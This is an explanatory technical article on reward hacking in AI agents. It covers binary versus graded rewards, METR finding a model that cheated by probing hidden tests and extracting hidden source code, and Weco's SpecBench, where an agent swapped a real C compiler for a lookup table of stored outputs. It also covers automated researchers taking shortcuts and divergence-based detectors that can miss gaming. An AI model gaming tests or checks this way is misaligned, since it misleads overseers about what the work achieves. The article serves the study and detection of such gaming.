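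*What Broke & Why* recommends continuous rewards over binary ones because they show which way a model should improve. In one common training method, the model answers a question several times, and the update depends on how each reward differs from the group's average. If every answer passes or every answer fails, there are no differences to learn from. With eight answers that each have a 1% or 99% chance of passing, this happens in 92% of groups. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports that rewards based only on outcomes saturated within a few steps, leaving little for the model to learn from.

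A pass/fail score can also limit gaming because it gives no reward for going beyond a pass, while a graded score rewards every further increase. For example, when the loop kept the highest-scoring candidate from the earlier pool with 1% exploits, the expected target peaked at 0.92 and then fell as the pool grew.

If the loop instead keeps the first candidate that passes, the result depends heavily on the pass mark but not on the maximum number of candidates, as long as one passes. In the table, the pass mark is in standard deviations above the average honest score.

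| Pass mark | Honest candidates that pass | Exploits among all that pass | Expected target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% | 0.53 |
| 1 | 16% | 6% | 0.95 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 31% | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 88% | −0.61 |

A moderate pass mark does slightly better than the best choice under the graded score, and a longer search can't make the result worse. A very high pass mark does badly because hardly any honest work reaches it. Binary scoring therefore limits gaming when honest work has a fair chance of passing. But the calculation only covers a loop that picks a candidate. An agent that learns from its passes can start to produce more exploits, as the model did in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*.

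Few experiments directly compare binary and graded rewards. The most useful is *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to make fewer false claims. The binary reward was 1 if a second model, the verifier, found no contradiction between the answer and a set of retrieved web documents, and 0 otherwise. The paper compared this with VeriScore, a graded reward that measures the share of an answer's claims that the documents support. It also tracked general answer quality with AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers.

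| Training | False claims in long answers | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 53.9 |

The model trained on VeriScore learned to write safe generalities and true but irrelevant statements, which raise the share of supported claims without helping the reader. The binary reward cut false claims slightly more than VeriScore did and had little effect on quality. Training on VeriScore did less damage to a smaller model with 4 billion parameters, lowering its AlpacaEval score from 41.7 to 38.4.

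This doesn't show that the scale caused the difference, because the two rewards also check different things. Chen and colleagues therefore tested variants of each. When they turned VeriScore into a pass/fail reward with a cut-off of 0.5, quality still declined. When they kept the binary reward's verifier but had it give a rating from 0 to 10, the model exploited the verifier's bias towards certain styles. The rating experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of the scale, and it supports the view that graded scores are easier to game. The cut-off experiment shows that making a poor check binary doesn't fix it. Both results come from one kind of task, and quality was itself judged by a model.

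The binary reward could also be exploited. Short answers contain fewer claims that can be contradicted, and when the penalty for moving away from the original model was weak, the trained model wrote very short, uninformative answers. Tripling the penalty prevented this. On short factual questions, "I don't know" also earned the full reward, so a model that never answered would have scored perfectly. The trained model declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in one set, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. This caution looks useful, but the reward alone didn't discourage the model from declining even more questions.

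Other evidence is weaker. Agentica and Together AI developed DeepCoder-14B, a coding model that earned a reward only if its code passed every sampled test. According to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepCoder-14B*, they avoided partial credit because it could lead to reward hacking. This was a sensible design choice, but not an experiment. METR found that o3 gamed 0.7% of its HCAST runs and did so more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, where scores are graded. However, on RE-Bench the agent could also see the whole scoring function, the tasks may have been harder, and the surrounding software was different. METR offers all of these as possible explanations, so the ratio is weak evidence about the effect of graded scoring.

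Whether a check errs towards accepting or rejecting work may matter more than whether it gives a score or a pass/fail verdict. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* compared an exact reward with seven verifiers, each with one deliberate fault. Training on one that erred towards accepting answers lowered the true reward in every repetition, significantly in most, and a second verifier of this kind did even more damage. Optimisation can exploit a check that wrongly accepts some bad work, whichever kind of result it gives.

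### Three time horizons for one model

Even a headline score on a fine scale can depend on pass/fail decisions about gaming. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long people would take to do tasks that the agent completes half the time (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

METR detected a higher rate of cheating in one model than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. In one case, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it scored runs with cheating.

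| Cheating runs count as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It normally counts cheating as failure, which gives the lowest figure. That is right if the question is whether the agent did the task honestly. But an agent that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so the figure may understate its ability. Any cheating METR missed would count as success and raise the figure. Counting all cheating as success treats the exploits as the capability METR wanted to measure. Discarding the runs avoids both assumptions but leaves no data for several of the informative long tasks, which is why that interval is enormous.

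METR still concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

### Tests that reject correct work

An invalid test can also fail correct work. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems that experts had already screened for faulty tests. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, which o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected many correct solutions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem description didn't mention.

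One problem asked for a change to a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The tests for the problem import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't named in the problem description. A correct solution without a function of that name fails as soon as the tests load. Recording the share of tests passed wouldn't help, because the import error stops every test in that file from running.

The audit deliberately covered problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set of 500. The faulty problems it found make up about 16% of that set.

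When tests reject correct work, a pass may reflect familiarity with the answer rather than skill. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly ask for, so they would fail otherwise correct solutions. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI also found evidence that models do better on problems they have seen in training, because training gives them details that the tests require.

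In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, after a second audit led it to estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken. This time the audit found significant numbers of both overly strict tests and tests that checked too little, so that incomplete solutions could pass. OpenAI's automated investigators, with a researcher making the final decision, identified insufficient checking as the main fault in 4.1% of tasks, while independent engineers did so in 9.4%. The best pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, the best model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark.

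## Comparing scores on visible and held-out tests

Timing the sales-report program on files that the agent has never seen would expose the stored report. For pass/fail tests, the equivalent check compares pass rates on the visible and held-out tests. A program that passes 98% of the visible tests and 60% of the held-out tests has a gap of 38 percentage points. This gap is a continuous metric, even though each test is binary.

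A gap between visible and held-out scores indicates gaming only if the specification covers everything the held-out tests check. Suppose the hidden sales files contain orders in foreign currencies, which the company never mentioned. A program that does everything the company asked for will still fail on those files and show a large gap.

*SpecBench*, a benchmark from the company Weco AI, adopts this condition explicitly. One of its tasks is to build a database that answers SQL queries. The visible tests check commands such as JOIN (combine two tables) and GROUP BY (summarise rows by category) one at a time, while a held-out test may use several in a single query. The specification says that the database must handle such combinations. Weco also wrote a reference program for each task that passes every test in both suites. These programs prove that an agent could pass all the tests, but not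 that the specification asks for everything the tests check.

Evaluators can also hold out tests of the same kind as the visible ones, such as more sales files from the same week. These catch a program that has memorised particular files, while a program that doesn't game the visible tests is unlikely to score lower on the held-out ones. Harder held-out tests catch more faults, but a program may also fail them without having gamed the visible tests.

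### Faster kernels that don't speed up training

An earlier Weco study, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, measured how often a selection loop produces gains on visible tests that don't carry over to held-out tests. The study appeared at the 2026 ICLR conference on machine learning, and its full text is an appendix to *SpecBench*.

The study used two benchmarks. In 43 tasks from KernelBench, the agent speeds up a kernel, a small program that carries out one neural network operation on a graphics processor. The visible score is the speed of the kernel alone, and the held-out score is the training speed of complete models that use it. The other ten tasks come from ALE-Bench and involve problems such as scheduling and packing. Their visible score covers a limited set of problem instances, and their held-out score covers the full hidden set.

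The agent used a tree search to choose among its edits. Each run lasted 100 steps, and the researchers ran every combination of task, model and set-up three times. Weco counts a run as reward hacking if the visible score improves but the held-out score does not. This happened in 73.8% of the KernelBench runs and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench runs.

They also measured the size of the discrepancy, as the relative improvement in the visible score minus the relative improvement in the held-out score. A kernel that runs 1.9 times as fast when tested alone but doesn't speed up training has a discrepancy of 0.9. The table gives the results for the basic loop.

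| Model | KernelBench: runs with gaming | KernelBench: mean gap | ALE-Bench: runs with gaming | ALE-Bench: mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 0.765 | 43.3% | 2.239 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 0.959 | 55.7% | 1.843 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 0.696 | 33.3% | 0.827 |

On KernelBench, GPT-5.1-Codex games least often but has the largest mean gap, while Claude Opus 4.5 games most often but has the smallest. A user who checks every result by hand might prefer GPT-5.1-Codex because it produces fewer false improvements. Someone who relies on the reported speed-ups might prefer Claude Opus 4.5 because it overstates them less.

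The difference in gaming rates is better established than the difference in mean gaps. The study gives margins of ±4.1 and ±3.1 points for the two rates, which are 13.5 points apart. The margins for the mean gaps are ±0.237 and ±0.070, and the gaps differ by only 0.263. On ALE-Bench, GPT-5.1-Codex has the highest rate of gaming instead of the lowest, so the rate doesn't seem to be a fixed trait of the model.

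The 73.8% probably also includes some honest work. Suppose a kernel takes up 2% of the training time and the agent makes it twice as fast. Training then speeds up by about 1%, which timing noise could easily hide, so the run would count as gaming even though the kernel is faster. A run also counts as gaming if the held-out evaluation fails, which could happen because the agent saved time by switching off the gradients that training needs, or because of an innocent incompatibility. The percentage therefore measures how often a visible gain didn't help in training, which matters to users, but it isn't the share of runs that used a trick.

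### More steps and self-critique

The study also reports a figure that rises from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100, but describes it in two ways. The abstract calls it the percentage of reward hacking. The results section calls it the gap between success on the visible tasks and success on the held-out tasks. These two quantities are related as follows:

share with a visible gain − share with a held-out gain = share with only a visible gain − share with only a held-out gain.

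The percentage of reward hacking is the first term on the right. It equals the difference on the left if no run improves only the held-out score, and is larger otherwise. Under either description, 57.8% is hard to reconcile with the 73.8% for KernelBench as a whole, since all runs lasted 100 steps. The two figures may cover different sets of runs.

The rise doesn't prove that later gains are more often false. As the loop searches for longer, more runs find at least one visible gain. If half of these gains were real however long the search ran, and the share of runs with a visible gain grew from 40% to 80%, the share with a false gain would grow from 20% to 40%. To show that the search increasingly turns to gaming, the researchers would need evidence that the fraction of visible gains that are real falls with more steps.

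They also tried to reduce gaming through self-critique. At certain points they showed the model the history of its run, including the code changes and scores, and asked whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If the model answered yes, the loop included this warning in later prompts. They did not change the score used to decide which versions survived. The table gives the share of runs with gaming, averaged over the three models.

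| When the model reviewed its run | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing each new best score worked best on KernelBench and worst on ALE-Bench. The ALE-Bench figures are very uncertain because they cover only ten tasks. If repeated runs on the same task tend to give the same result, the standard error of a 44% rate is about 16 percentage points. On KernelBench, reviewing 15% of steps helped but reviewing 10% or 20% didn't, which is hard to explain, so part of that improvement may be chance. These results give little reason to rely on self-critique, though they don't show that it is useless.

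### Whole programs in SpecBench

*SpecBench* has 30 tasks in which agents write complete programs. The reference programs range from about 1,500 lines of code for a JSON parser to about 110,000 for an operating system kernel.

Visible scores were close to 100% for most combinations of agent and search strategy, so they barely distinguished good programs from bad ones. Held-out scores varied widely. The coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had an average gap of roughly 43 to 48 points between its visible and held-out scores under each of the three search strategies.

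Larger tasks tended to have larger gaps. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points (28 in the abstract) for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. By this estimate, the 90th percentile would be about 50 points higher for the largest task than for the smallest. The largest gap on any task below 10,000 lines was 21 points, while some runs on tasks above 25,000 lines reached 100 points, which means the program passed every visible test and no held-out test. But the fit has an R² of only 0.21, so size accounts for about a fifth of the variation and is a poor predictor of the gap on any single task.

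Program size may not be the cause either, because the density of the visible tests changes with it.

| Size of reference program | Average lines | Average visible tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 5,100 | 53 | 10.4 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13,800 | 66 | 4.8 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 45,600 | 54 | 1.2 |

The large programs have about as many visible tests as the small ones, so each test has to cover far more code. This fits Weco's explanation that the number of ways parts of a program interact grows much faster than the number of tests. The programming language also differs, since seven of the nine short tasks are in Python, while all the long ones are in C or Go. Giving one large task many more tests would help to separate these explanations.

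Weco ran a version of this experiment. It first added visible tests that combine features, then added more of them at about the difficulty of the held-out tests. On the SQL database, adding the first set cut the gap from 35 to 9 points. On a C compiler, the gap rose by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. Weco suggests that richer tests help if the agent could have combined the features but had no signal to do so, and may backfire if the combinations are too hard for it. The gap can also shrink only because harder visible tests lower the visible score, so the held-out score is the better measure of whether the program improved.

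Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and for the agents Claude Code and Codex it clearly increased in later steps. The 90th percentile of the gap often increased as well. If the gap existed only because early versions were unfinished, more steps should have brought the two scores together.

No search strategy was consistently the best. Tree search gave Codex its highest held-out score, but gave another agent, OpenCode, its largest gap between visible and held-out scores. Codex had its largest gap with a strategy that refines a single program and always keeps the version with the best visible score.

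### A lookup table selected over a compiler

The clearest case of gaming came from a task to write a C compiler, which translates C code into processor instructions. Codex worked on it under AIDE, a tree search that expands the most promising program found so far. At one point, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones.

Later in the same run, the agent compiled the visible test programs with GCC, an established compiler already on the machine, and stored what each program printed in a table of 2,900 lines. The resulting "compiler" computes a hash of its input (a short fingerprint of the text), finds the matching entry in the table and produces code that prints the stored output. It can't compile programs that aren't in the table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out tests.

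AIDE selected the lookup table over the genuine compiler because it scored higher on the visible tests, 97% to 53%. The lookup table's held-out score was 43 points lower than the compiler's, so this is proxy gaming in the strict sense.

Either the held-out score or the gap would have identified the better program here. The genuine compiler had a gap of 10 points and the lookup table had one of 97. But choosing the program with the smallest gap would be a bad rule, because a program that fails every test in both suites has a gap of 0. On this task, gaps ranged from 0, for programs that didn't work, to 99 points, with a median of 55. Evaluators need the held-out score as well as the gap. However, if a loop repeatedly selects on the held-out score, that score becomes another visible score.

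### Large gaps without a trick

Weco's researchers inspected the generated programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, a program's features failed to work together, or the program mishandled unusual cases.

One agent built a SQL database that passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out tests. The agent had written separate code for each command. When a query joined employees with departments, grouped the result by a joined column and then filtered it, the grouping code couldn't find the columns that the join had produced. *SpecBench* counts the 65-point gap as reward hacking but says that the agent did not hack deliberately.

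Intent isn't part of the definition of proxy gaming, but this case still differs from the lookup table. The starter code contained only stubs, so a database that passes 35% of the held-out tests is an improvement. The agent had raised both scores, one by much more than the other. Gaming depends on how the two scores change, which the gap between them doesn't show. An evaluator should therefore compare successive versions and look for steps where the visible score rises and the held-out score stays level or falls.

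Even an agent that never sees a test can score lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones if the held-out tests are harder. Suppose each feature of a program works with probability p, independently of the others. If a visible test uses one feature and a held-out test uses three, the expected gap is p − p³.

| Visible pass rate | Held-out pass rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
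| 50% | 12.5% | 37.5 |
| 80% | 51.2% | 28.8 |
| 90% | 72.9% | 17.1 |
| 95% | 85.7% | 9.3 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

In this example, a useless program and a perfect one have the same gap, and over much of the range a larger gap just means weaker work. This may partly explain why stronger models had smaller gaps in *SpecBench*, although even the strongest had some.

But this kind of difficulty can't explain the largest gaps. If the visible pass rate is 98%, a held-out test would have to combine about 34 features for its pass rate to fall to 50%. Many programs must therefore have had faults that the visible tests missed, either because the agent fitted its code to those tests or because it never designed the parts to work together.

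A control experiment could separate the effect of optimisation from the difficulty of the tests. The same agent would write programs from the specification without seeing any tests, and the researchers would then score them on both the visible and held-out suites. If programs from the normal loop had larger gaps between the two scores than control programs with the same visible score, the difference would come from optimising on the visible tests.

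Scores from small test suites are noisy. The SQL task has 11 held-out tests, so the drop from 35 to 9 points with richer visible tests amounts to about three tests. At a true pass rate of 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 11), or about 15 points, compared with about 5 points for an average task in the benchmark, which has 93 held-out tests. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because tests that depend on the same code tend to fail together.

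### One compiler with three different gaps

Weco also tested a C compiler that agents had written for another project. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes how he asked 16 agents to write a compiler that could compile the Linux kernel. Weco says the agents developed it against the GCC torture suite, a set of over 900 C programs for testing compilers.

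Weco cites this compiler as evidence that human guidance doesn't prevent reward hacking, and says that humans supervised its development continuously. But Carlini says that his agents worked "without active human intervention". The accounts also differ on the compiler's size (186,000 lines according to Weco, 100,000 according to Carlini). Weco says that it passes the full torture suite, while InfoQ (2026) says that it passes 99%. The result is therefore weak evidence about human guidance, but it shows how much the gap depends on the choice of held-out tests.

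The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 held-out tests, a gap of 14.5 points. Almost all of the 50 held-out failures involved invalid programs. The suite contains 61 such programs, including one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The compiler should report an error for each, but it silently accepted many of them. It passed over 97% of the tests on valid programs that combine features.

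These failures count only if rejecting invalid programs was already part of the task. Weco treats it as a part of the C language that the torture suite never checks. The draft C standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2005) largely supports Weco's view. It requires a compiler to produce at least one diagnostic message if a program breaks a syntax rule or constraint, and gives the example of a variable declared twice with different types.

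However, a footnote in the ISO draft allows a compiler to translate an invalid program successfully. A compiler that prints a warning and continues could therefore conform to the standard and still fail a test that requires an error. Carlini's stated goal was to compile Linux, whose code is presumably valid. The silent failures are faults under the C standard, but for someone who only wants to compile Linux, reporting invalid code is a new requirement.

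The 14.5-point gap could also be too small, because 150 of the 299 held-out tests came from the torture suite, which the agents had used to develop the compiler. If the compiler passed all 150, it passed 99 of the other 149, or 66%, and the gap rises to 31 points. If only valid programs that combine features count, the gap is below 1 point. The size of the gap therefore depends on what the compiler's users wanted and which tests its agents had not seen.

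### Exploits that also pass held-out tests

A gap of zero doesn't rule out gaming either. Suppose every sales file the company has collected, visible or hidden, happens to list its orders by date. If the agent removes the step that sorts them, the program runs faster and still prints correct reports for all these files, so both scores rise together. The fault appears only when a branch sends in an unsorted file.

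Copied solutions can also pass both suites. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, list hacks such as searching a project's local version history and finding its reference solution on GitHub. A reference solution passes the held-out tests because it is correct. However, like the published sorting network in the AutoLab task, it isn't evidence that the agent could have written one.

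Some of the best-documented shortcuts that carry over come from agents that do research. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, notes that such shortcuts can work even on a held-out split. He takes the cases from an earlier report by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong language model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The score was the "performance gap recovered":

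PGR = (accuracy of the trained model − accuracy of the teacher) / (accuracy with true labels − accuracy of the teacher).

"Accuracy with true labels" is the strong model's accuracy when it learns from correct answers. A score of 0 means the trained model is no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

In the mathematics task, the model had to judge whether proposed solutions were correct. The agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem is often the right one. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says that one agent then skipped the teacher and told the strong model to choose the most common answer. In the coding task, several language models had written the proposed solutions. The agents worked out how to group the solutions by model and which groups were more often correct. Both shortcuts give accurate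 labels, but neither involves learning from a weak teacher, which was the point of the research.

Wen and colleagues' held-out tests used mathematics competition problems from a different source than the training data, and harder coding problems from the same collection. The methods that exploited the shortcuts still did well because these tests had the same weakness. Frequent answers tend to be correct in both sets of mathematics problems, and the researchers presumably collected the coding solutions for both sets in much the same way. The agents also received their held-out scores after every submission, which allowed other kinds of gaming.

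None of the researchers had predicted these hacks, although they had put substantial effort into removing exploitable patterns. After the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new hacks. The researchers recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets. They did this with two methods that the agents had found while working on a third task, predicting which of two chat replies people prefer. The best method scored 0.97 on that task, compared with 0.23 for two researchers who spent a week tuning existing methods. According to Anthropic, it scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse.

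This is good evidence that the best method wasn't just a trick that worked on the chat data. The second method's failure on coding doesn't show that it was a trick, because a useful method can also fail on a new dataset if it only works on a narrow range of tasks. The second method relied on what the strong model could already do without training, and Wen and colleagues found that this ability was much weaker for code than for mathematics.

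The best method didn't produce a statistically significant improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. They tested only one idea, and they suspect their simple way of scoring answers caused this result.

Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the gamed entries, and it recommends inspecting the agents' methods as well as their results. Inspection can find an exploit that leaves no gap between visible and held-out scores, because a reader can see that a method that ignores the teacher is not what the task asked for. A language model can do some of this inspection, and in *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), adding held-out tests to such a judge brought only minimal improvement.

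New datasets also leave out anything that nobody thought to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested whether methods from automated researchers preserved a model's abilities, but only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction following. The methods may have harmed other abilities, as the paper acknowledges.

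## Measuring distance from trusted behaviour

A person who reads an agent's methods can find exploits that pass every held-out test, but reading takes time. Software can do part of this work by comparing what the agent does in each situation with what a trusted baseline would do, and flagging the agent if the two differ greatly. This requires no held-out tests or measurement of the target, but it requires a baseline that people have good reason to trust.

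Suppose the company's baseline is an older agent whose edits the company's developers have checked. When the report program is slow, the baseline simplifies a loop with probability 0.7, changes how the program reads files with probability 0.2, and stores results for reuse with probability 0.1. The new agent takes the same three actions with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Let P be the new agent's distribution, Q the baseline's, and M their average, which is (0.55, 0.2, 0.25).

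The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* averages the KL divergences of P and Q from M:

JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

The *Hellinger distance* compares the square roots of the probabilities:

H(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))² )

In the example, the two KL divergences are 0.061 and 0.077, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.069 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The Hellinger distance is √0.071, or 0.27. Neither measure changes if P and Q swap places, and both stay finite even if the agent does something the baseline never does. Their maximum values are 0.69 nats and 1.

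Storing results might mean printing a saved report whenever the test file comes in, which is an exploit, or keeping the price list in memory, which speeds up every file. The distances are the same in both cases, so, like KL divergence, they show that the agent's behaviour has changed but not whether it has improved.

An evaluator who can't read the probabilities directly has to estimate them from recorded actions, which adds noise. If two identical agents choose among k actions and the evaluator records n actions from each, the estimated Jensen-Shannon divergence between them averages roughly (k − 1)/(4n) instead of zero. For three possible actions and ten records from each agent, this is 0.05, almost as large as the real difference in the example. With 100 records from each, it is 0.005.

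### Sudden drops in true reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, proposed this kind of comparison to detect proxy gaming. They trained reinforcement-learning agents in four simulated environments: road traffic, COVID-19 restrictions, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty proxies for these environments. Some gave the right concerns the wrong weights, for example by penalising lane changes too little. Others measured a different quantity, such as average speed instead of average commuting time. One monitored speed only near where two roads merge.

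The researchers then varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of these cases, it fell suddenly because the larger agents had switched to a different strategy.

One switch happened where cars join a motorway from a ramp. The agent controlled some of the cars, and its proxy was the average speed of all of them. Smaller agents merged their cars, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp. If 20 cars all slow to 22 metres per second to allow a merge, the average speed is 22. If one car stops and the other 19 travel at 25, the average is higher, at 23.75, even though the stopped car never arrives.

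Such drops are hard to predict from a trend. Suppose merging gives an average speed of 22 for every agent, while blocking the ramp gives 18, 20, 21.5 and 23 for four agents of increasing size. Blocking works better for larger agents because they time the stop better. Each agent learns the faster option, so only the largest one blocks the ramp. The three smaller agents all have the same commuting time, so extrapolating from their results would predict no change for the largest. The warning sign is that the speed from blocking rises with size, but this doesn't appear in the smaller agents' results because they never chose to block.

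In most cases, Pan and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between proxy and true reward. The correlation was lower after training but still high, so an alarm based on it would need a sensitive threshold. The alarm in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) goes off only when a correlation is more than 0.5 below its expected value, so it could miss cases like these.

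### The Polynomaly task

Pan and colleagues turned the problem into a benchmark called Polynomaly. A detector receives a trusted policy and a set of unknown policies, and must identify which unknown policies have low true reward without seeing that reward. The trusted policy is a small or medium-sized agent whose true reward is acceptable but not the highest. One of the researchers labelled the unknown policies as acceptable or problematic based on their true reward, and the benchmark excludes ambiguous ones.

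The detectors run each unknown policy 5 times in traffic and 32 times in the pandemic. At every tenth step in traffic, and at every step in the pandemic, they measure the distance between the policy's action probabilities and those of the trusted policy in the same situation. (The paper's formula for the Hellinger distance has no square root, so it would give 0.071 in the earlier example.) The detectors then summarise the distances by their mean or their range, which is the largest minus the smallest. The table gives the AUROC of three detectors.

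| Task | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Merging, speed measured only near the ramp | 16 (9) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Merging, speed instead of commuting time | 23 (7) | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Pandemic, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

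Each detector does well on some tasks but has an AUROC below 0.60 on at least one. On the pandemic task, the mean Jensen-Shannon divergence does no better than guessing, while the range of Hellinger distances does well. A mean can hide a few large deviations. Suppose a gaming policy is 0.02 from the baseline in 195 of 200 steps and 0.9 from it in the other five, while an honest policy is always 0.05 from it. The means are 0.042 and 0.05, so the honest policy looks more suspicious, but the ranges are 0.88 and 0. The large pandemic policies gamed their proxy by imposing restrictions earlier than the small ones, which may have produced a few large deviations.

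However, an evaluator wouldn't know in advance which summary to use, and the benchmark is too small to settle the question. The task in the first row has seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, which makes 21 pairs, so reversing the order of a single pair changes the AUROC by almost 0.05. On the pandemic task, the AUROC of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.16.

### Small changes that lead to different situations

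Polynomaly's detectors compare actions in the situations that the unknown policy reaches, but not the situations themselves. Suppose a safety check can't be restored once it is disabled. At each step, the baseline policy disables it with a probability of 0.01%, and the unknown policy with a probability of 1%. The Hellinger distance between their actions is only 0.06 at each step, but the chance that the check is off after 200 steps is 2% under the baseline and 87% under the unknown policy.

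Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan give a medical example in *Correlated Proxies*. In the diabetes simulator, a policy whose proxy put weight on the cost of insulin tended to give slightly less of it than the baseline did. Its actions stayed close to the baseline's, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. (Pan and colleagues had used this simulator the other way round, with health risk as the proxy and cost as the target, so the same policy could be gaming in one study and success in the other.)

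Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare *occupancy measures*, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the target over the states and actions that the baseline visits, and they define gaming as optimising such a proxy and getting a policy with a lower true reward than the baseline. By this definition, a self-optimising agent whose true reward drops below that of its own best version isn't gaming as long as it stays above the baseline.

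Their distance is the *chi-squared divergence* of the agent's occupancy measure μ from the baseline's, μ₀:

χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ₀(s, a) − 1, summed over all states s and actions a.

χ² divergence grows much faster than KL divergence when an agent often does something that the baseline almost never does. Suppose the agent uses an exploit 10% of the time. If the baseline uses it once in 1,000 times, KL is 0.37 and χ² is 9.8. If the baseline uses it once in a million times, KL rises only to 1.06, while χ² rises to about 10,000.

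Let r be the correlation between proxy and target under the baseline. Measure each policy's gain over the baseline in standard deviations of the relevant reward under the baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

gain in target ≥ ( gain in proxy − √((1 − r²)·χ²) ) / r.

If r is 0.8 and χ² is 4, the square root is 1.2. An agent that has raised the proxy by 1.6 standard deviations must have raised the target by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If it has raised the proxy by only 1 standard deviation, the bound is −0.25, so the target may have fallen.

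The bound gives some information about direction, which a distance lacks, because it depends on how much proxy reward the agent gained for the distance it moved. The proxy gain cannot exceed √χ², so the bound guarantees an improvement in the target only if the agent achieves more than √(1 − r²) of that maximum. If r is the cosine of an angle between proxy and target, this fraction is the sine of the angle, as in the stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues.

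To apply the bound, an evaluator needs a good estimate of r, which requires measuring the target on some of the baseline's behaviour. The bound also guarantees nothing if the agent does anything the baseline never does, such as a coding agent inventing a new algorithm, because χ² is then infinite.

The experiments in *Correlated Proxies* penalised distance during training instead of flagging finished policies, so they are only indirect evidence about detection. The table shows the true reward in three environments, with the traffic and diabetes figures in thousands. Less negative numbers are better.

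| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
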